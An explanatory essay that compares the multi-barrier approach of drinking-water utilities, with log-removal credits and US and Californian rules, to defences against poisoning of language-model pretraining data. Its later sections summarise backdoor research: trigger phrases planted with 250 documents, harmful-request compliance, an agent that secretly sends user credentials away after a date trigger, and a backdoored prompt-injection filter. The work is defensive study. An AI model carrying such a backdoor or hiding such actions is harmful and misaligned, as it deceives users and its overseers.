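# Can the multi-barrier approach of drinking-water utilities protect AI pretraining data from poisoning?

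## What is a poisoned training corpus, and what is the multi-barrier approach to drinking water?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. It acquires most of this ability in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the text of a huge corpus. Most of that corpus is public web pages. Strangers can edit or add to many of those pages, so they can get their own text into the corpus. Data poisoning means deliberately planting text in training data to change what the resulting model does.

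Water utilities have a similar problem. They draw on rivers, lakes and wells that they do not fully control, and they deliver water to people who cannot check it themselves. No single safeguard always works, so utilities use several in a row, from protecting the water source to preparing an emergency plan in case the other safeguards fail. Engineers and regulators call this the multi-barrier approach. Whether it could also protect a pretraining corpus depends on how similar the two systems are at each step.

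### How a web page becomes training data

The route usually begins with Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies web pages in bulk and publishes the copies. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris et al., 2026) lists C4, The Pile, RefinedWeb, Dolma, FineWeb and DCLM among the open corpora that draw on it, and reports that the web portions of the GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM training data do too. The paper studies the crawler's fetch policy, the rules that determine which addresses it visits and how persistently it returns. No later step can recover a page the crawler never fetches, which helps a defender because poison on that page cannot enter the corpus by this route.

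Few developers publish what they do with the copies, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and code for every stage of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process. Its researchers started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from December 2024. Software first extracted the text from each page and discarded the formatting code, which left 252.6 billion documents.

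The team next applied simple rules to drop pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, documents full of symbols or internal repetition, and documents with common spam phrases. A small language classifier then kept only English. Together, these filters removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion. The team then removed duplicates in three passes, starting with exact copies, then near-identical documents, then long passages that recur across the collection. This left 9.7 billion documents. The pass for exact copies alone removed about two thirds of the remaining documents, so someone who posted the same text in a thousand places would have gained little from the repetition.

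In the last step before training, the team scored every document with a quality classifier, which they had trained to tell helpful explanations and chat answers from ordinary web text. They then sorted the documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers and decided how much of each group to use. In their example, they discard the bottom 40% of a topic and repeat the top 5% seven times. The model may therefore read some documents that survived the earlier steps several times and others never. The score depends on how a text reads, not on who wrote it or why.

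The finished mix held 5.93 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. About three quarters of them came from web pages, and the rest came from academic papers, computer code, mathematics and encyclopedias.

Other developers follow much the same steps in a different order. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compares two open pipelines. FineWeb applies several sets of hand-written rules and removes near-duplicates at the end, while DCLM removes duplicates earlier and finishes with a learned quality classifier. Company pipelines can be similar. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens whose web portion also came from Common Crawl and went through extraction, URL and language filters, deduplication and two filtering models. Its developers also blocked domains known to be malicious and added a classifier for sensitive content. Those two measures come closest to a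 defence against hostile text, since the other steps are designed to make training cheaper and the model better, not to detect planted text.

Training also has stages. After pretraining, the Olmo team trained the model on 100 billion tokens of selected material, much of it mathematics, code and questions with answers, and then on long documents. Post-training turned the result into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate example answers, in preference tuning it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and in reinforcement learning it receives a reward for answers that pass a check. The last stage is deployment, when the developer, or another company that has obtained the model, makes it available to users.

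No one party controls this chain. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, assign the early steps to three groups. Site owners decide whether outsiders can put text on a page, for instance in a comment section. Crawl operators such as Common Crawl, or developers with their own crawlers, determine what gets copied and how it becomes plain text. Model developers control the cleaning and then the training. The person who plants the text has little direct control over any of these steps. Graf and colleagues estimate the inclusion probability, which is the chance that text an outsider tries to place on a web page ends up in the final corpus. They calculate it as the product of three probabilities, one for each group's part of the chain.

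### Backdoors and other kinds of poison

A poison document is a text that someone deliberately adds to training data to change what the model does. Much of the research concerns documents that create a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a whole situation.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested a harmless backdoor. Their poisoned models wrote normally until a set phrase appeared in the prompt, and then wrote gibberish. The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the phrase, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, and it is very high for random gibberish. They counted a rise of more than 50 points as a working backdoor, and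 250 poison documents were enough to produce one in every model size they tried.

Most backdoors need a different measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues used it for a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They also measured how often the model stayed in English when there was no trigger and when a phrase merely resembled the trigger. An attacker wants all three rates to be high. A tester who does not know the trigger will then see normal behaviour, so ordinary evaluations can miss the backdoor. Gibberish is a convenient stand-in for worse behaviour. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor during fine-tuning that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused.

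Poison can also work without a trigger. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts backdoors with poisoning that lowers a model's performance across the board. Graf and colleagues study a subtler kind, which biases a model's output. They trained models on text that promoted one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus or the reverse, then compared pairs of sentences that were identical except that the two names were swapped. A poisoned model assigns a higher probability to the sentence more favourable to the promoted company, and its answers to ordinary questions on the subject may be biased the same way.

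The two kinds of poison call for different defences. A backdoor is hard to find because nobody can try every possible phrase. Any tester can measure a planted preference, but it looks like the opinions that honest web pages already contain, and the tester needs some idea of what the model would have favoured without the poison. The attack success rate does not apply to a planted preference, because there are no triggered inputs to count. A barrier that stops one kind of poison may do little about the other. Water engineers are used to this problem, since a step that kills bacteria can leave a dissolved chemical untouched.

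### The five barriers in a water system

The multi-barrier approach is a coordinated set of procedures, processes and tools that together prevent or reduce the contamination of drinking water between its source and the tap. One of its best-known statements comes from Canada. Justice Dennis O'Connor led the Walkerton Inquiry into the contamination of a town's water in Ontario in May 2000, which killed seven people and made more than 2,000 ill, as Dale (2002) reported in *Part Two of Walkerton drinking water report released*. In the second part of the inquiry's report, published in 2002, O'Connor listed five types of barrier:

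- Source protection keeps the raw water as clean as possible. Typical measures are a plan for the watershed (the land that drains into the source), better sewage treatment upstream, or the choice of another source.
- Treatment removes contaminants or inactivates them, often in more than one step. A plant may filter the water first and then disinfect it with chlorine, ozone or ultraviolet light.
- Secure distribution keeps the water safe in the pipes. Utilities maintain the pressure so that nothing seeps in, and they leave a small residue of chlorine in the water, which goes on working all the way to the tap.
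- Monitoring reveals when something has gone wrong. It includes automatic instruments, alarms and shut-off valves, and also logbooks and the study of trends.
- Planned response covers what people do once they know. Utilities rehearse emergency plans, and the authorities can order households to boil their water.

Other writers count more barriers, usually because they include training or management. O'Connor left good management and effective regulation off his list because he saw them as the way a utility achieves all five barriers.

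O'Connor also named the hazards each barrier should address, some of which arise inside the system. Disinfection, for example, creates chemical by-products that the treatment plant must then control. Monitoring is meant to address breakdowns that nobody has noticed. Planned response is meant to prevent staff from acting too late or failing to tell the health authorities and the public in time.

A series of safeguards is a multi-barrier system in O'Connor's sense only if each one seldom fails and they fail for different reasons, so that one mishap cannot disable them all. A strong barrier also does not make up for a weak one. O'Connor describes a utility that treats its water properly and then stores it in the open, which may undo the treatment. Water engineers also quantify how much contamination each treatment step removes, and regulators limit how much may remain.

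### Candidate counterparts in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers already sort their defences by stage. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey that predates today's assistants, distinguishes between cleaning the training data, using training methods that limit the influence of malicious examples, inspecting and repairing the finished model, and screening inputs while the model is in use. Li and colleagues group defences more simply, as before, during and after training. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, the defences available depend on whether the defender has the training data, a separate set of clean data, control of the training procedure, and the model's parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts. A developer may have all four, while a company that rents a model over the internet may have none.

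A catalogue of defences by stage lacks two things that make the water approach work: a known amount of removal at each step and a reason to expect the steps to fail separately. Searches in December 2026 found no published work that supplies these by matching a water utility's barriers to the stages of pretraining. The nearest is an essay by Mainelli (2026), *Digital Backwash*, which likens the web to a fouled well and recalls John Snow, the physician who traced an 1854 London cholera outbreak to a single pump. Mainelli calls for an "internet epidemiology" to track down the worst sources of bad data and cut them off. The essay is about low-quality AI-generated text, and it proposes no series of barriers and no limits. An anonymous primer, *Data Poisoning*, explains the attack by comparing training data to a factory's reservoir and the attacker to someone with access to one small stream that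 feeds it. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* applies the language of toxic exposure to AI systems as a whole, not to the text that goes into them.

The pairings below are therefore untested proposals, and any of them may be wrong. Treatment has two rows because a water plant can either remove a contaminant or make it harmless and leave it in the water, and both methods may have an equivalent for training data.

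| Barrier in a water system | Candidate counterpart (proposed, not established) | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|
| Source protection | Restrictions on who can change the pages that crawlers copy; preference for trusted sources; provenance, a verifiable record of where a document came from and who could have changed it | Site owners, crawl operators, developers |
| Treatment that removes contaminants | Ordinary data cleaning, plus filters built to find poison | Developers |
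| Treatment that inactivates contaminants | Training methods, including post-training, that keep poison from having a lasting effect | Developers |
| Secure distribution | Protection of the cleaned corpus and the finished model against tampering; checks on inputs and outputs that stay active in use | Developers, companies that deploy the model |
| Monitoring | Tests of data, filters and trained models for signs of poison, with alarms and logs | Developers, outside testers |
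| Planned response | Withdrawal of the model, warnings to users, retraining without the poison | Developers, companies that deploy the model, regulators |

Secure distribution is the barrier that fits AI models least well. Water can pick up contaminants anywhere in the pipes, whereas a finished model in storage changes only if someone tampers with it or trains it further on new data. Planned response is weaker for AI because users of a poisoned model have no remedy like boiling water, which households can do within minutes of an order. Graf and colleagues warn that a developer may have to retrain the model from scratch. Pretraining and the two stages that complete the base model took about 47 days for the larger Olmo 3 model on a cluster of up to 1,024 specialised processors, and that model is small compared with the leading commercial ones.

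An attacker can study the filters, whereas bacteria in a river cannot study the treatment plant, and this difference affects every row. Graf and colleagues assume an adversary who can run publicly released filtering tools on a text before posting it. Such an adversary could choose text that passes several filters at once, so the barriers would fail together. O'Connor demands separate causes of failure to prevent this.

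## How do water utilities decide how much treatment is enough?

A water utility in the United States calculates how many treatment steps to install and how much contamination each one must remove. It measures the contamination in its source, compares the result with the level that regulators accept in delivered water, and installs enough treatment to remove the difference. If nobody can reliably measure the accepted level, regulators prescribe the treatment itself. The calculation needs a unit that works equally well for a bed of sand and an ultraviolet lamp.

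### Log removal

That unit is log removal. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets national standards for drinking water, gives the formula in its guide *Surface Water Treatment Rules* (2020):

log removal = log₁₀(N₀ / N)

N₀ is the number of organisms in the untreated water and N is the number in the same volume after treatment. EPA uses the term log inactivation, but the arithmetic is the same for removal. Each additional log is a further tenfold reduction, so a 1-log step leaves one organism in 10, a 2-log step one in 100 and a 3-log step one in 1,000. A 0.5-log step leaves about a third. These differences are easy to miss in percentages, because 99% and 99.9% look nearly equal even though a 99% reduction leaves ten times as many organisms.

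Logs also make it easy to combine treatment steps. Suppose a filter lets through one parasite in 1,000, and an ultraviolet lamp behind it leaves one in 100 of those able to infect anyone. Multiplying the fractions gives one parasite in 100,000 still infectious after both steps. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the engineer can add 3-log and 2-log to get 5-log.

This sum is always right if someone has measured the water before the first step, between the steps and after the second. But engineers usually take each figure from a separate test of that step. They then assume that the lamp disables the same share of the parasites that get through the filter as it does of parasites in general. If the parasites that get through the filter are also unusually good at surviving the lamp, the true total is lower than the sum.

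Federal rules give similar treatment steps in a row less credit than the sum of their individual credits. The Long Term 2 Enhanced Surface Water Treatment Rule (LT2; EPA, 2006) allows up to 2-log for one bag filter, a fabric filter inside a pressure vessel. Two in a row can earn at most 2.5-log, and the manufacturer or utility must test them together. A conventional plant, which clumps particles together, lets them settle and then filters the water, receives 3-log, but a second bed of sand or carbon after it adds only 0.5-log. An ultraviolet lamp, which works differently, adds its full credit. Text filters would call for the same caution, because two classifiers that each catch 99% of poison documents provide 4-log together only if documents that fool the first are no more likely than others to fool the second.

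### How a treatment step earns its credit

To find the credit for a chemical disinfectant, operators multiply its concentration in milligrams per litre by the contact time in minutes. They look up the product, called CT, in a table for the temperature of their water. For 3-log inactivation of the parasite *Cryptosporidium* with ozone, LT2 requires a CT of 30 at 10 °C, for example 2 milligrams per litre for 15 minutes. Near freezing, the requirement rises to 72. Chlorine dioxide, a weaker disinfectant for this purpose, needs a CT of 830 at 10 °C. EPA derived the tables from laboratory experiments and added a margin for uncertainty, so a plant that reaches the listed CT will probably achieve at least the listed inactivation. Operators must measure temperature, concentration and contact time every day during the hour of peak flow.

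The similar measure for ultraviolet light is dose, which is the light's intensity multiplied by the exposure time, in millijoules per square centimetre. A dose of 12 earns 3-log credit against *Cryptosporidium*, but the same credit against viruses takes 143, because EPA based that figure on adenovirus, the most resistant waterborne virus that researchers had studied. Each treatment step therefore receives separate credit for each contaminant. Chlorine works well against viruses but poorly against *Cryptosporidium*. Utilities allowed not to filter must therefore use at least two disinfectants, each of which must alone meet the full requirement for at least one of the target organisms.

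Some treatment steps have no formula because performance varies from product to product. In published tests, bag and cartridge filters achieved anywhere from 0.5-log to 3.6-log removal, and the manufacturer's stated pore size did not predict the result. EPA therefore requires a challenge test. The tester adds a known number of *Cryptosporidium* or a harmless stand-in, such as plastic microspheres, to the water, runs it through the filter and counts what comes out. The filter must not remove the stand-in more easily than the parasite. The tester measures a bag filter when it is new, half clogged and fully clogged, and uses the worst of the three results. If the tester tries fewer than twenty filters, the worst filter determines the whole product line's rating.

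LT2 then adjusts the credit for what a test of a few samples cannot show. A membrane is a very fine filter, and experiments have found that an intact one can remove up to 7-log of the parasite, so the main danger is a leak. Operators must normally check for leaks every day by applying air pressure and watching whether it falls, and the membrane receives no more credit than this check can verify. Bag and cartridge filters cannot be checked this way, so EPA subtracts 1-log from the test result of a single filter, which leaves a bag filter that removed 3-log in the laboratory with a credit of 2-log in the plant.

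### Goals, limits and treatment techniques

The amount of treatment also depends on how clean the water must be. The Safe Drinking Water Act, the main US drinking-water law, requires EPA to set that standard in two steps. EPA first sets an unenforceable maximum contaminant level goal (MCLG), the level at which it expects no harm to health, with an adequate margin of safety. It then sets a maximum contaminant level (MCL), an enforceable limit on the contaminant in water that reaches users, as close to the goal as is feasible.

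Bromate, for example, is a disinfection by-product that forms when ozone reacts with bromide in the source water. The goal for bromate is zero because it may cause cancer, but the enforceable limit is 0.010 milligrams per litre, a concentration that laboratories can measure routinely. A utility samples its treated water and compares the result with the limit. It can choose how to comply, for instance by using less ozone.

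When utilities cannot feasibly measure a contaminant in treated water, EPA may instead impose a treatment technique, a legal duty to treat water in a stated way. Its 1989 rule on surface water did this for viruses and for *Giardia*, another intestinal parasite. According to EPA, the goal for both is zero because any exposure carries some risk. The rule requires utilities to reduce viruses by at least 4-log and *Giardia* by at least 3-log.

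A utility can meet a treatment technique requirement and still deliver some of the contaminant. It has to prove that its equipment ran as prescribed, which gives weaker assurance than measuring the contaminant in the water. Similarly, a developer that cannot count the poison documents left in a cleaned corpus could at most show that it had applied filters of known strength.

### *Cryptosporidium* and the 2006 rule

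US regulators have applied this method most completely to *Cryptosporidium*, their hardest case. The parasite causes diarrhoea, which can be fatal in people with weak immune systems. It travels through water as an oocyst, a capsule four to five thousandths of a millimetre across with a thick wall that resists chlorine. Utilities long relied on filters to remove it, but some oocysts are small enough to slip through. Experiments showed that a dose of ten oocysts could infect healthy volunteers, and EPA estimated that a single infectious oocyst has a 4% to 16% chance of causing infection.

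The goal for *Cryptosporidium* is zero, and there is no MCL. LT2 aims to bring treated water below one infectious oocyst per 10,000 litres. EPA acknowledged that the approved laboratory methods could not routinely measure a level that low. The standard sample is about 10 litres, so at the target level only one sample in 1,000 would contain an oocyst. The laboratory finds only about 40% of the oocysts in a sample, so a utility would need some 2,500 samples to count one, which would take about two centuries at one sample a month.

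The target does not remove all risk. EPA calculated the daily risk of infection as the product of four numbers:

daily risk = oocysts per litre of source water × fraction left after treatment × litres drunk per day × chance of infection per oocyst

The agency assumed that people drink about one litre of tap water a day, 350 days a year. If the source water contains 0.1 infectious oocysts per litre, 3-log removal leaves one per 10,000 litres. At that level, the agency estimated 17 to 60 infections a year per 10,000 people. LT2 allows this small, explicit risk because treatment cannot eliminate it entirely.

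The scheme relies on measuring the source water, where oocysts are far more common, because utilities cannot measure the treated water well enough. A large utility that filters its water tests the source for two years, usually once a month, and calculates an average. The rule uses this average to place each treatment plant in one of four classes, called bins. The last column of the table is calculated from EPA's figures and is not part of the rule. It shows the oocyst concentration that would remain if a plant's source water had the highest concentration in its bin and the plant achieved exactly the required removal. Bin 4 has no upper boundary, so its entry uses the lowest concentration in the bin.

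| Bin | Oocysts per litre of source water | Total removal or inactivation | Extra treatment for a conventional plant | Calculated remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.075 | 3-log (credit for conventional treatment) | None | 1 in 13,000 litres |
| 2 | 0.075 to below 1 | 4-log | 1-log | 1 in 10,000 litres |
| 3 | 1 to below 3 | 5-log | 2-log | 1 in 33,000 litres |
| 4 | 3 or more | 5.5-log | 2.5-log | 1 in 105,000 litres |

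Getting from 3 oocysts per litre to the target requires a removal of log₁₀(3 ÷ 0.0001), or about 4.5-log. Bin 4 requires one log more, which would keep a plant within the target until its source reached about 32 oocysts per litre. EPA justified the stricter requirements in Bins 3 and 4 on the grounds that those plants were more vulnerable. It expected most filtered systems to fall in Bin 1 and need no additional treatment.

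The boundaries also reflect the limits of measurement. EPA and its advisers considered requiring extra treatment from 0.01 oocysts per litre. Twelve monthly samples of 10 litres total 120 litres, so two oocysts in a year would have put a utility over that line. At the actual boundary of 0.075, it takes nine. The sampling rules also reduce the chance that a contaminated source passes as clean by luck. A utility with 24 monthly samples must use the average of its worst twelve consecutive months instead of the two-year average. For a plant whose source is about three times as contaminated as the boundary, EPA calculated that this lowers the chance of wrongly placing it in Bin 1 from 6.2% to 1.7%. A utility can skip testing if it installs the full 5.5-log treatment.

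To obtain the extra logs, a utility chooses from a list that EPA calls the microbial toolbox. Ozone, ultraviolet light and membranes receive credit according to their doses or test results. Drawing river water through the sand of the bank into a well is worth 0.5-log if the well is at least 25 feet from the river, and 1-log if it is at least 50 feet away. A programme to control pollution in the watershed is worth only 0.5-log, a fifth of what a conventional plant in Bin 4 needs to add. To get this credit, the utility must identify the sources of contamination, commit to specific actions and report on them every year. The state grants the credit for carrying out an approved plan rather than for a measured fall in oocysts, and can withdraw it if the utility neglects the plan.

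Plants in Bins 3 and 4 must get at least 1-log of treatment from a shorter list of physical barriers and disinfectants, so they cannot comply through watershed control and better management alone. Because a watershed can change, the rule also provides for a second round of source testing, beginning six years after the first classification. Applying the scheme to a training corpus would likewise require first estimating how much poison the raw text contains.

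### Indicators and what they miss

Between source tests, operators rely on indicators, which are easy to measure continuously and show whether a barrier is working. The main indicator for a filter is turbidity, or cloudiness, which an instrument measures in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU) from the light that particles scatter. A filter that lets other particles through is probably letting oocysts through as well, even though most oocysts do not make water visibly cloudy. Conventional plants must keep filtered water at or below 0.3 NTU in 95% of each month's measurements and never exceed 1 NTU. A plant that stays at or below 0.15 NTU in 95% of measurements receives an extra 0.5-log credit under LT2, because studies have linked very clear water to better removal.

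Utilities test for coliform bacteria because they are common in faeces and easy to grow in a laboratory. Finding them in the pipes suggests that sewage has got in or that disinfection has failed. Under the rule in force when EPA issued LT2, no more than 5% of a larger system's monthly samples could contain coliforms. A later revision turned that limit into a trigger for inspecting the system. Chlorine kills coliforms much more easily than it kills *Cryptosporidium*, so a test that finds no coliforms is only weak evidence that the parasite is absent.

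An outbreak in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, in the spring of 1993 showed how much can get past these checks. MacKenzie and colleagues, in *A massive outbreak in Milwaukee of cryptosporidium infection* (1994), examined the city's two treatment plants, tested ice that residents had made at the time and surveyed households by telephone. They concluded that Cryptosporidium oocysts had passed through the southern plant's filters and estimated that 403,000 people had fallen ill. At least 50 people with severely weakened immune systems died, according to later research that EPA cites. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) called it the largest waterborne outbreak documented in the country. The other 29 outbreaks linked to drinking water in 1993 and 1994 made a total of 2,366 people ill.

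The indicator, turbidity, rose markedly in the treated water from 23 March, but the plant stayed open until 9 April. MacKenzie and colleagues judged that neither the water-quality standards nor the testing of patients was adequate to detect the outbreak. Laboratories confirmed only 739 cases, about one for every 545 people who fell ill. In 1998, EPA lowered the turbidity limit that 95% of measurements must meet from 0.5 to 0.3 NTU, and the maximum from 5 to 1 NTU.

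Meeting the tighter limits did not guarantee that water was free of *Cryptosporidium* either. In LT2, EPA describes a survey by Aboytes and colleagues (2004), who analysed 1,690 samples of treated water from 82 plants and found infectious *Cryptosporidium* at least once in 22 of the plants. Every plant with a positive sample met the standards of the time, and many had very low turbidity. The survey shows that a good indicator reading cannot establish that water is free of the parasite, but it does not show that filtration generally fails, since only 1.4% of the samples were positive. An indicator that works for one barrier may also not work for another. Turbidity tracks the performance of sand filters fairly well, but EPA found no strong relationship between turbidity and *Cryptosporidium* removal in bag and cartridge filters.

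### Stricter rules for recycled wastewater

California requires much more treatment for municipal wastewater, the most contaminated source a utility can use. In direct potable reuse, a utility purifies this wastewater and sends it straight into the drinking-water system or to the inlet of a drinking-water plant. No lake or aquifer holds the water in between, so poorly treated water can reach households quickly. Since October 2024, the California Code of Regulations' *Pathogen Control* section has required treatment designed for 20-log reduction of viruses, 14-log of *Giardia* and 15-log of *Cryptosporidium*. EPA reports that the state's older rules for reuse through groundwater require 12-log, 10-log and 10-log, respectively.

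EPA's *Summary of California's Water Reuse Guideline or Regulation* explains how the state arrived at the new figures. Officials started from the highest concentrations they expected in raw sewage, including 10,000 *Cryptosporidium* oocysts per litre. They then calculated the reduction needed to keep the risk below one infection per 10,000 people per year, which was 11-log for *Cryptosporidium*, 16-log for viruses and 10-log for *Giardia*. They also modelled a serious treatment failure and added 4-log for each organism as spare capacity. The state therefore plans for the worst source water and a failed barrier at the same time. The risk it allows is at least 17 times lower than the risk EPA estimated at the LT2 target.

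The spare capacity must come from different kinds of barrier, so a plant cannot reach 15-log by repeating one filter. For each organism, the plant needs at least four separate processes, each with at least 1-log of credit. No process may count for more than 6-log, however well it performs in tests. The processes must normally include a membrane, a chemical disinfectant and ultraviolet light, which work in three different ways. An inspector can use these conditions to check whether a plant meets O'Connor's demand that barriers fail for different reasons.

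The California Code of Regulations also requires a challenge test with the organism most resistant to the treatment process, or a stand-in for it. The process can be credited with no more removal than it achieved in 95% of the results. An equivalent test of a data filter would have to use the poison documents most likely to evade it, rather than a convenient sample of known attacks.

While the plant is running, a computer continuously adds up the credits. A process that drifts outside its tested operating range loses its credit until it recovers. The total must reach 20, 14 and 15 logs at least 90% of the time in each month, and it may never fall below 16, 10 and 11. If a plant with exactly 15-log for *Cryptosporidium* loses a process worth 4-log, it still has 11-log and may keep delivering water while staff make repairs. If it loses a process worth 6-log instead, it drops to 9-log, and the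 computer must stop delivery automatically. Within 60 minutes of learning of the failure, the operator must notify the state and every water system that receives the water directly.

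## How much poison does it take to change a model?

A limit on the poison in a training corpus can be either a share of the corpus or a count of poison documents. A share, such as two poisoned tokens per million, is the closest equivalent to the US limit on bromate in drinking water, which is a concentration. The choice matters because corpora keep growing, and a fixed share permits more poison in a larger corpus while a fixed count does not.

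Researchers used to describe the amount of poison as a share of the training data. Zhang and colleagues (2024), who devised the gibberish backdoor described earlier, assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data. This makes large models look safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would need more poison to reach the same share. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used in a much larger set of experiments, published in October 2025. They tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned documents.

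### Pretraining: 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found makes the best use of a given computing budget. Souly's team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount of text, which made eight combinations of model and corpus. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poison documents at random through each corpus and repeated every run with three random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, for a total of 72 models.

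None of the models trained with 100 poison documents acquired the backdoor, but those trained with 250 did, in every combination of model and corpus. After the trigger, the perplexity of the text rose by more than 200 points, well above the threshold of 50. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the corpus for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack was no weaker on the larger model, even though the poisoned share of its corpus was more than 20 times smaller. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in each run, after the model had seen a similar number of poison documents, regardless of how much clean text lay between them.

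The constant number might also result from two effects that happen to cancel out. Larger models learn from fewer examples, so they might need less poison, but their larger corpora dilute it more. The runs with half and twice the usual text are evidence against this, because they varied the amount of clean data at a fixed model size and the result did not change. However, they cover only a fourfold range of clean data, in the two smallest models.

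To separate the factors further, the team ran a second series of experiments, in which they continued pretraining a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models with published intermediate versions, on data that included poison for the English-to-German backdoor. In one set of runs, the share of poison ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack success rate still tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. In another, the team started from versions that had completed about a quarter, half or nearly all of their original training. With the same learning rate, which sets how strongly each update changes the parameters, all three acquired the backdoor after about the same amount of poison.

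The arrangement of the poison made a small difference. A model learns in batches, groups of texts that it processes together before each update of its parameters. Souly and colleagues filled 10%, 25% or 50% of a poisoned batch with poison and inserted such a batch at every step, every second step or every fifth step. The frequency of poisoned batches hardly mattered, but when the batches were denser, the model had to see more poisoned examples in total for the attack to work. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poison, and that putting many examples into one update wastes some of them. This does little to help defenders, since a few hundred documents scattered through a web corpus will rarely share a batch.

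Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor, but slowly. The team trained several poisoned Pythia models for at least 1,700 more steps this way. Success rates fell at different speeds depending on how the poison had been mixed in, but the team compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. In a separate run, the model saw five batches of pure poison near the end of pretraining and then only clean text. Its success rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further reduction took much longer than the last. Over the same period the model stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, so a tester would have been less likely to find the remaining backdoor by chance.

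These experiments have two important limits, which Souly and colleagues acknowledge. The planted behaviours were simple, and more complex ones may need more poison. The team also tested only a simplified version of post-training, not a realistic one. They fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. But those examples corrected exactly the behaviour the team had planted, and a developer who does not know what an attacker planted cannot write such examples.

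Later work suggests that the figure of 250 documents does not carry over to harder targets. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter model after post-training and found a success rate of at most 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents, even with 32 attempts per prompt, compared with about 20% when poison made up 0.1% of the corpus. The evidence from pretraining therefore supports measuring the poison needed for simple backdoors in number of documents, but it does not establish one number that applies to all of them.

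### Fine-tuning: from a few examples to a thousand

Most of the later experiments poisoned fine-tuning data instead, because fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining. Fine-tuning sets usually contain thousands of examples, so poison often makes up several per cent of the data or more. An outsider could hardly poison that large a share of a web corpus. Fine-tuning also starts from a model that already has most of its abilities. The numbers below therefore can't be used to estimate how much poison pretraining would require, but they show what the required amount depends on.

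Souly and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, for their harmful-request backdoor. They increased the whole dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that the number of poisoned examples still largely determined success. A program that searches for simple equations fitted the results with this one:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. According to the equation, an attacker would need about 17 poisoned examples for a 50% success rate in a dataset of 1,000, and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. Making the dataset 100 times larger therefore adds about three to the number of poisoned examples needed. The team cautions that many other equations would fit the same data, so this one summarizes the measured range but is a poor guide beyond it.

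Training settings can matter more than the proportion of poisoned data. When the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets of 1,000 examples to answer in German after a trigger, it needed 20 poisoned examples for a success rate above 80% at the highest learning rate it tried, and 90 at the lowest. A developer could therefore change how many poisoned examples an attack needs by changing only the learning rate.

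A more complex behaviour took much more poison in *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026). The target was an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. Once the system date reached a chosen year, the poisoned agent did what the user asked but also sent the user's login credentials to an outside address, without mentioning it. The team fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests.

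No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even where poison made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The team found no steady trend when they sorted the runs by the share of poison instead of the count. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs with identical data amounts but different random seeds ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Their training losses, the usual measure of how well a model has fitted its data, differed by no more than 0.007, so a developer watching the loss would have had no warning.

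The share of poisoned examples did affect how well a backdoor stayed hidden, because clean examples taught the model to behave normally without the trigger. Of the 36 backdoors installed in models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 activated on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 activated that rarely. In pretraining, clean text always vastly outnumbers poison, so an attacker gets this concealment without extra effort.

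At the other extreme, Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, needed about two dozen poisoned examples. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of additional parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. Lelle used it to turn a 1.5-billion-parameter model into a filter that recognises prompt injections, which are inputs that try to hijack another AI system. The poisoned examples trained the filter to accept such inputs when they contained a trigger. With 546 clean examples, 10 poisoned ones had no measurable effect, while 15 gave a 31% success rate on average and 24 gave 94%.

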